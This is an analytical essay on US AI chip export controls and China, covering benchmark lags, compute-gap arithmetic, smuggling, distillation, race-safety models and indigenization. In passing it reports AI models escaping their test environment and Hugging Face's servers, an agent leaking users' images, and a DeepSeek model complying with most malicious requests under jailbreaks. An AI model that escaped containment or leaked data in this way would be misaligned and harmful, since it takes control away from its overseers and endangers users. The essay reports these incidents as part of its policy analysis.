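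DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, but the company chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included tests that no developer could have seen. On one of those tests, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. Both organizations had an interest in the result, since CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS and DeepSeek was advertising a product, but CAISI's method is better.

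Epoch AI reached a similar result with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Between 2023 and December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which now come mainly from China, were four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months, a shorter lag than the six to ten months it had found in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

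In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that only two very recent American models did better on one widely used ranking. It also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that the model had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took the same view.

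In government tests of hacking ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28 or 29. When the testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the best American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20, and Kimi K3 on none. The tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, but that is the field that most worries security officials.

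Many press reports give the gap as a percentage, which is a poor guide to how far China lags in time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) gives a figure of 2.7% from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey. On an easy benchmark every good model scores in the nineties, so a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 were six points apart on a set of science questions and 34 points apart on the software task.

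On broad tests in 2026, American models led Chinese ones by roughly four to eight months. The lead is shorter in the weeks after a strong Chinese release and longer in hacking. These comparisons use only released models, so they would miss any advantage American companies have in models they haven't released.

### Turning a compute gap into months

A simple formula connects the compute gap with the lead. It uses effective compute, the number of operations a developer can perform multiplied by how much each operation achieves. Algorithms that get the same result from a sixth of the operations are as good as six times the chips.

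Suppose effective compute grows g-fold each year on both sides, and a rival always has k times less of it. The rival reaches today's American level after L years, when its growth has made up the factor k:

g^L = k, so L = ln k / ln g

In 2025 OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives g = 24. The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which gives g = 15. If only algorithms improved, g would be 6. The table converts three compute gaps into months.

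| Compute gap (k) | g = 6 | g = 15 | g = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 times | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 times | 15 | 10 | 9 |

The faster AI progresses, the shorter the delay a given gap causes. A tenfold gap sets the rival back 15 months at g = 6 but about nine at g = 24. The lead in months shrank between early 2025 and mid-2026, but this alone doesn't show that the controls failed. The lead would also have shrunk if China's share of the world's chips had stayed the same while AI progress sped up.

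The delay grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so halving a tenfold gap to fivefold shortens the delay by only 30%. A regulator who halves China's compute adds three to five months to the delay, whatever the initial gap.

With a sevenfold gap and current rates of growth, the formula gives a lead of seven to nine months, close to CAISI's figure of eight. This agreement is only weak support for the formula, because plausible values of k and g give leads from five months to more than a year. Several of the formula's assumptions are also doubtful.

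Converting a gap in compute into a fixed lead in time assumes that both sides improve at the same rate. If researchers need compute to find better algorithms, the country with fewer chips should also find them more slowly, and the lead would grow. Suppose effective compute grew 15-fold a year in the United States and tenfold in China. The lead would then grow each year by 1 − ln 10 / ln 15, or about 0.15 years, which is almost two months. But algorithms also spread through published papers, open models and engineers who change jobs. This tends to reduce the lead, because a Chinese company that can read about an improvement does not need the compute that went into finding it.

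The formula also counts only effective compute, though data, talent and a company's skill at training models to use tools matter too. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic and leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have much better memory. Comparing H100-equivalents may therefore understate how far behind China's older chips put it in serving users.

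### Smuggling, rental and distillation

Chinese developers have had three ways around the controls: smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and American models from which to learn.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put the chips that had reached Chinese users despite the rules at over 1.5 gigawatts in December 2026. For comparison, OpenAI's fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

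Without 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, China would have had two-thirds as much compute. By the formula's rough estimate, its developers would then have been almost two months further behind at g = 15. Across Epoch AI's whole range, smuggling shortened the lead by roughly one to three and a half months. That is a serious loss, but it leaves most of a seven- or eight-month lead in place.

The scale of overseas rental is harder to estimate. The best evidence of its importance is Chinese companies' reaction to the November 2026 rule restricting it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who expect the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. The lag would grow by less than the interval. If each new model started out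 equally far behind the frontier, doubling the interval would make Moonshot's best model three months older on average. The companies also have a motive to make the rule sound harsh, either to win licences or to excuse late products. Moonshot may also keep some of its access, since BIS can still grant licences.

Chip controls do not stop distillation, which needs no chips from the United States. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, learning some of what the stronger model's owner had to discover. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, and have recently become better at detecting those who do.

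People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that one US official said Washington sees it as the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The troubles of Z.AI, another Beijing developer, support a middle view. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources blamed American safeguards against distillation for part of the delay and expected the new chip rule to push the launch into 2027. Z.AI instead released a smaller model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the smaller model match models three or four times its size.

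Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 did so much better in general rankings than in the hacking tests. American companies block most requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their products' answers would have had few good examples of hacking to learn from. Nobody outside Moonshot knows whether this is what happened.

Forecasts at the end of November 2026 assumed that Washington and the American companies would close all three routes together. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggested in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026) that the lead, then three to six months, could grow to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gave nine months as the upper end. At g = 15, a lead that grows from four and a half months to nine means that Chinese developers lose about two-thirds of their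 effective compute. That is possible if rental and distillation mattered as much as the companies' complaints imply, but the effect would take time to show, because models already in training will still come out.

### What China would have had without the controls

None of these measurements isolates the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies had less money than American ones before 2022 and still do. The Stanford AI Index puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out a large amount of state money, but even without the controls China probably would not have bought as many chips as the United States.

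The formula lets one split the lead in two. Write the compute gap as k = k₀ × c, where k₀ is the gap that would exist anyway and c is the factor that the controls add. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so

L = ln k₀ / ln g + ln c / ln g

and the second term is the time the controls buy.

AI Futures Project calculated that the controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. Without the controls, the same spending would have bought 1.6 times the compute. With c = 1.6 and g = 15, the controls buy about two months. This estimate of c is low because it holds spending fixed. Chinese companies would probably have spent more if they had been able to buy Nvidia's best chips freely and build large clusters with them.

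A higher estimate starts from the defenders' best numerical argument. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, finds that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, the chips would give the country more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the sale would raise China's total from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 5 million. That makes c = 2.5, which is a delay of about four months at g = 15.

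The true effect might be larger still. CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on building new AI data centres, so a chip sold to China is likely to be one that an American buyer does not get. If all 3 million had come out of the American total, the gap would have fallen from about seven times to a little over two, a difference worth about five months. The January 2026 rule is meant to prevent this by forbidding exports that delay American orders.

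The controls probably account for two to five months of the lead. This range is a rough calculation from other people's estimates, based on the compute China actually had, including smuggled chips. It suggests that Chinese developers would have trailed by some months even without the controls, and that lifting the controls would shorten the lead but not end it.

Sceptics think the controls buy even less time than this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington has treated chips as a permanent chokepoint while AI developers were learning to do more with fewer of them. Its main example is DeepSeek, which produced models close to the frontier at a much lower price than its American competitors. CAISI's tests partly support this, since DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

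Some evidence also suggests that the controls helped to push Chinese researchers towards efficiency. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers shifted more of their attention than Americans did to compressing models and running them efficiently. They also counted how often programmers copied open language-model software to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The comparison with American projects helps to rule out worldwide causes, such as the arrival of ChatGPT a few weeks after the first controls, but not causes specific to China, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association.

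Efficiency gains are a weaker objection to the controls than they look. American companies can use the same methods, especially when Chinese developers publish them, and can apply them to more chips. An improvement that both sides adopt raises g and shortens the lead in months, but it doesn't change the ratio between the two sides. Jin and colleagues also note that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia's H800, which the first set of rules allowed, so its early success is better evidence of a gap in those rules than of the futility of controls.

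Chatham House adds that the race now depends on how quickly companies and governments put AI to use, not only on who has the best model. That may be right, but running models for many users also takes compute. Running models accounted for half of OpenAI's compute demand in 2025.

The case for the controls has weak points too. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that Chinese founders name the controls, rather than money or engineers, as the main constraint on their work. This is the best qualitative evidence for the controls, and the reports about Moonshot and Z.AI fit it, although blaming Washington gives founders an excuse to offer investors. FDD also argues that smugglers deliver only small, irregular batches that are no use for building a large cluster. Epoch AI's later estimate that smuggled chips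 make up a third of Chinese compute makes that hard to accept as a general claim. Irregular batches could also work well for serving users, which would free better chips for training.

FDD's claim that a control can leak and still work is better supported. Smugglers charge more because chips are scarce, and higher prices are one way the controls cause delay. The delay should also have grown over time. Chips last for years, and Chinese companies already had legally bought American chips when the controls began. As those wear out or become obsolete, the companies will depend more on smugglers, licences and Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

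## What a lead is worth against a racing and a sincere government

The controls probably account for two to five months of the American lead. If the only benefit of those months were to hold back a hostile China, the controls would clearly fail the no-regret test. The better argument for the controls is that a lead also gives American developers time to make AI safe, and that Americans gain from safe AI whatever the Chinese government intends.

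### The argument that controls pay off either way

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made most of this argument in public, in separate pieces over nearly two years. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 just after DeepSeek's R1 model set off a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and take millions of chips to build. He expected American companies to have those chips. If Chinese companies had them too, he argued, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead because it could put more talent and money into military uses. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. Since AI can help build better AI, he thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

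The essay deals only with a China that would use AI for dominance, and the safety half of the argument came later. In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models faster and with fewer checks, and would make governments reluctant to regulate them. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He set a limit on the slowdown, which Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports: democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. The full argument has four premises:

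1. Compute largely determines who builds the most capable AI, and the controls limit China's compute.
2. The resulting lead denies a racing China military and economic advantages.
3. The lead also lets American developers slow down for safety without being overtaken.
4. An AI catastrophe would hurt Americans whatever China's intentions, so they benefit from the extra caution in either case.

If all this is right, the controls improve safety even against a sincere government. They would pass the no-regret test if that gain outweighed their harm. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the companies that the controls hold back, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

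The premise about compute is the best supported, and the others need more examination. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within Washington's control that could let China close the gap. Evidence of China's compute shortage broadly supports this claim, although distillation also matters.

### What a lead denies China

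The clearest example of a military advantage is hacking. Anthropic cites its Mythos model of April 2026, which can combine several software flaws into one attack, and argues that the Communist Party could have used such a model against American infrastructure if a Chinese company had built it first. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Here a lead of a few months is worth having, because defenders can repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool.

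This benefit doesn't depend entirely on Beijing's intentions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight Chinese model can strip out its safeguards, so delaying Chinese models also delays criminals and other governments. A sincere government might stop its companies from publishing the most dangerous models, which would make the delay less valuable, but until then American defenders would gain from the extra time.

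Lasting military dominance would need a lead of much more than a few months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year in both countries, that gap amounts to a lead of less than 11 months. A 12-month lead would require 15 times China's compute, and a 24-month lead would require 225 times. Anthropic could reply that a compute advantage compounds as AI models take over more of the research, but the larger leads would then depend on an effect that nobody has measured well.

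Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, points out that a better model does not by itself make drones, mine minerals or train soldiers. Bauschard also notes that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control, yet assumes when discussing China that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If they did not obey, a Chinese lead would be less useful to Beijing than Amodei fears, but no less dangerous.

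Still, even a short lead is valuable against a racing government, because an advantage limited to hacking and intelligence would matter in a crisis over Taiwan.

### How a lead could make a race safer

Economists and philosophers have used models of technology races to study the claim that a lead improves safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents one of the first such models for AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The probability that the world then avoids catastrophe equals the winner's safety level.

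A team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins safely, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from overtaking is then about s − Δ, and its payoff from letting the leader win is s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

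s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which means s > Δ / e

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing, so s = Δ / e, capped at 1. The table shows the resulting chance of catastrophe.

| Lead (Δ) | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

This supports the defenders of the controls, since a longer lead makes the race safer in every column until the risk reaches zero. But the chance of catastrophe also rises with enmity. In this calculation, the follower's enmity, not the leader's, limits how careful the leader can be. So if the United States is ahead, the more Beijing dislikes an American victory, the less careful American developers can be.

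Controls could therefore lengthen the lead and still make the race more dangerous, if they increased China's enmity (e) by a larger proportion than they increased Δ. If the lead is eight months and Δ is proportional to it, controls that supply two of those months have made Δ a third larger, and controls that supply five have made it about 2.7 times as large. A racing government probably starts with an e near 1, which leaves it no room to rise, so controls can only help. A sincere government might start at 0.3. If controls pushed it to 0.5, a rise of two-thirds, the race would become more dangerous if they had supplied two months of the lead and safer if they had supplied five.

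Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams and, more surprisingly, extra information can increase the danger. Information can do this because a team that knows it is barely ahead has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay there.

More than two teams are racing, which weakens the defenders' argument. In the model, the gap that matters is between the two fastest teams, and in 2026 both are American. Slowing China does not change the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei recognises this and proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Unless the American companies restrain one another, a lead over China gives none of them much room to slow down.

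The model also assumes a single finish line, but Anthropic itself describes AI as a continuing contest with no final winner. If several countries eventually build dangerous systems, a lead only determines who faces the danger first. A careful American company could spend eight months making its model safe, and a careless rival could then release an equally capable one.

### When helping the leader backfires

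In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe examine races in which each state can gain ground by cutting corners and everyone shares the resulting risk. They study how the leader's and the follower's incentives change with their positions. A larger lead does not by itself guarantee a safer race. In Armstrong's model the follower's recklessness never matters, because the follower always loses. In real races the follower can win by luck. A state that is far behind will almost certainly lose if it plays safe, so it gives up little by cutting corners.

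The total risk can be written as

R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the leader's chance of finishing first, a is the chance of catastrophe if it does, and b is the chance of catastrophe if the follower wins. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | p | a | b | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lead | 70% | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| Longer lead, leader takes more care, follower doesn't react | 80% | 15% | 30% | 18% |
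| Longer lead, leader takes more care, follower gambles | 80% | 15% | 50% | 22% |
| Longer lead, leader takes no more care, follower gambles | 80% | 20% | 50% | 26% |

Helping the leader lowers the risk if the leader is the more careful side, if it uses its lead to become more careful still, and if the follower doesn't take much more risk in response. With these numbers, the benefit would disappear if the follower's own risk rose above 55%, even if the leader used its lead to become more careful. If the leader changed nothing, the follower's risk would only have to rise above 35%.

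Anthropic gives some evidence that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse, and are weaker evidence about whether a company would keep control of a very capable system. American companies have a poor recent record on control, as when OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's servers.

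The value of a lead depends on the Chinese government's intentions. A sincere government would probably take almost as much care as the United States, so making America the likely winner instead of China would reduce the risk very little. Nearly all the safety benefit would then have to come from American developers slowing down, so it is important to know whether they would.

### Are American developers using the lead for safety?

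President Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry needed a slowdown or regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be some guardrails but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Congress was divided and inactive, and that major safety legislation looked unlikely before a serious incident.

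Trump and Amodei want to use the same lead for different purposes. If a country slows down by three months to check its models, it has three months less of a lead to deter or outcompete China. Counting the whole lead as both a military advantage and time for safety therefore double-counts some of the benefit of controls. Safety work can also help a country compete, though, because a government can make better use of AI systems it can trust.

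Trump's position has softened since then. Later in September, his administration agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It has also issued an accord on superintelligence that, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), recommends industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Neither the hotline nor the accord requires companies to slow down.

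The companies have gone further, at least in what they say publicly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of pretraining loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In December Anthropic's Kaplan replied by publishing his company's figures for it. He welcomed the exchange but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other proposals, partly because a company could game it.

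In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed another kind of limit, a cap on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese account of the proposal that draws on TechCrunch, says it lacks detail and doesn't mention government intervention. The article also quotes their reason for wanting common standards, which is to keep more cautious companies from falling behind in what is again the race between American companies.

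*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI says that in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. TechCrunch, as relayed by 凤凰网, reported that the September pause followed a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent leaked users' images. Accidents seem to have prompted these pauses. A company with no lead over China might also have had to stop, though it would have found stopping harder.

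Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence for the defenders, because the company slowed down and gave the American lead as one reason it could. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection that China will catch up by saying that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

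These measures gain little time, however. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

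A law could use much more of the lead. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company. If it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, Lifland expects it would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. That is close to the two to five months of lead that the controls provide. The controls could therefore roughly make up for the delay from a serious safety measure, but Congress hasn't passed one.

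Even that might be too little. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei is more optimistic about what a year or two could achieve. He also believes that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. If he is right, using the lead earlier would have been a mistake, and the fact that it has done little for safety so far is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems. The lead could still be useful if companies or Congress decided to use it for a slowdown.

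### Firmness can deter or provoke

The analysis so far takes China's attitude as given. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined how one state's policy changes another's behaviour and contrasted two models that lead to opposite advice.

In the deterrence model, the other side is an aggressor looking for weakness. Concessions encourage it to ask for more, and firmness makes it stop. The usual example is Hitler, whom Britain and France tried to appease in the 1930s. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security but cannot be sure of each other's intentions. One side arms out of fear, the other takes this as a sign of aggression and arms too, and both end up less safe. People who hold this model often cite the years before 1914. In a spiral, firmness makes the conflict worse, and conciliation can end it.

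Jervis didn't think either model was always right. Which one applies depends largely on what the other state wants, and a state in a spiral tends to misjudge this. Its leaders know they have no plans to attack and assume the other side knows it too, so they see ambition as the only explanation for its hostility. If Washington treated a frightened China as an aggressor and China responded by racing, American officials would take the racing as proof that they had been right.

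If China is racing, chip controls withhold technology it wants to use against the United States and show that Washington will make sacrifices to stop it. Anthropic's hopes for 2028 follow this logic, since it expects an overwhelming American advantage in AI to deter aggression. If China is sincere, the same controls look to Beijing like a rival's attempt to gain and keep a decisive advantage.

In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Jervis argued that fear of this kind is worst when attackers have an advantage over defenders and states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI chips come close to meeting the second condition, because the chips that train a medical model can also train a military one. Amodei says he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance without denying China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, but a limit on total compute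 reduces those benefits along with China's military capability.

It is uncertain whether the other condition holds, but the defenders' own argument implies something like it. Amodei's unipolar world is attractive because a temporary lead might become permanent. A Chinese official who believed this would have good reason to act before that happened. Bauschard makes this objection, citing a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to general AI. Such an attack would be an extreme response, and a lead of four to eight months seems too small to provoke it. The risk would be greater with the two-year lead Anthropic wants.

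### What remains if China is sincere

Some of the lead's value holds whether China's government is racing or sincere. Extra months to repair software are useful no matter who would otherwise get the hacking tools first. Extra months for safety research are also useful if American companies use the time that way, and the lead protects against a sincere government being replaced by one that isn't. But the largest part of the lead's value is denying Beijing military and economic power, which is a gain mainly if China is racing or would use AI aggressively.

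The safety benefit also has a competitor when China is sincere. American developers need a lead in order to slow down safely only if Chinese developers won't slow down with them. An agreement would remove that need, and could last much longer than a lead. Suppose that the controls supply m months, that American developers spend a fraction f of them on safety, and that an agreement would provide T months. If the controls reduce the chance of an agreement by d, they add to the expected time for safety only when

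f × m > d × T

With m = 4 and f = 0.5, which is generous given what companies have done so far, the controls lose time overall if they reduce the chance of an agreement that would provide five years by more than about 3 percentage points. For an agreement that would provide only two years, the limit is about 8 points. Even these limits are too high, because a month of agreement slows dangerous systems in both countries, while a month of lead slows them only in America.

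If even a sincere Beijing and Washington had almost no prospect of agreeing, though, perhaps because neither could verify the other's compliance, d would be close to zero and the lead would be the only time available. Amodei proposes seeking coordination while keeping the controls, and Anthropic thinks China will engage more productively when America is far ahead. If Anthropic is right, d would be negative and the controls would help on both counts. Lifland would first pause American AI research to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would try to slow China down only if the negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race.

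## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

The controls can add to the American lead only while China needs foreign chips, and critics say they shorten that time. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Chinese chips become more profitable, and Beijing has a stronger reason to pay for better ones. This speeds up indigenization, the replacement of foreign chips, tools and software with Chinese ones.

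Critics say the controls speed up China's own chip industry. They are right if China becomes able to do without foreign AI chips sooner than it would have if the United States had never restricted them. Rapid growth in the industry since 2022 doesn't prove this, because the industry was already growing quickly. A Chinese plan for self-reliance from before 2022 doesn't refute it either, since a government can carry out an old plan faster once it has a reason to hurry. The dispute is about how much the controls add to a push for self-reliance that was already under way.

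### How lost sales could lead to better Chinese chips

The argument that the controls speed up China's chip industry starts with customers. Huawei released a large AI chip in 2019, but Chinese companies mostly preferred Nvidia's, which were faster and had better software. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that the company had once held 95% of the Chinese market. Eric Xu of Huawei now says that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), although Huawei concedes that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports a projection that Huawei will have about 60% of the market by the end of 2026.

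The controls probably moved more demand away from American suppliers than the rules required. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers Washington had put on its restricted lists. According to a trade-law summary, *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, these suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list. They feared that a lawful buyer might pass the goods on to a restricted one. Each dropped customer then had a reason to try a Chinese supplier.

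Higher sales can pay for research. Biren, a Shanghai chip designer, took in $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, about 21 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hart. That is still very little next to the $2.4 billion in chips that Nvidia sold China in a single quarter, all of them older models that Washington had licensed (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Huawei, which is much larger than Biren, said in September that its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, would come out in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, as Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports.

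Huawei also admitted at the same event that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). This weakens the critics' case for now. While Huawei sells every chip it can make, another lost Nvidia sale lengthens the queue for Ascend chips and perhaps raises their price, but output cannot grow until the factories expand. The demand created by the controls probably helped Huawei most in 2022 and 2023, when it still had to win customers.

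The Chinese state has put money into its chip industry in three large rounds. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes broad chip controls, lists them in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* as 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion, or $47.5 billion, in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. If the third had also grown by 47%, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so a very crude estimate of the extra money prompted by the controls is 45 billion yuan, or $6 billion. Even that comparison is shaky, because the 2019 round followed American sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and may itself have been partly a response to American restrictions. The sum is also small beside total Chinese support. ITIF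 cites the historian Chris Miller's estimate that all levels of government together have probably spent the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, America's 2022 subsidy law for chip factories, in almost every year since 2014.

The controls give Chinese makers of chipmaking tools customers who will put up with worse machines. A chip factory normally avoids new suppliers because one unreliable machine can ruin many chips, but a toolmaker can't improve its machines unless factories use them. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes an early case. In 2019 Yangtze Memory, which makes storage chips, began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories because it expected American controls, though no significant ones applied to it yet. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers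 worked on the campaign full-time, and the company formed several partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

A threat was therefore enough to set off indigenization, which supports the critics. It also means that much of the effect came from the shock of 2018 and 2019, and Washington can't undo it now simply by relaxing a rule. In a later series, CSIS (2024) calls the replacement of American parts "design-out" and considers it a more far-reaching result of the controls than smuggling.

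### An ambition older than the controls

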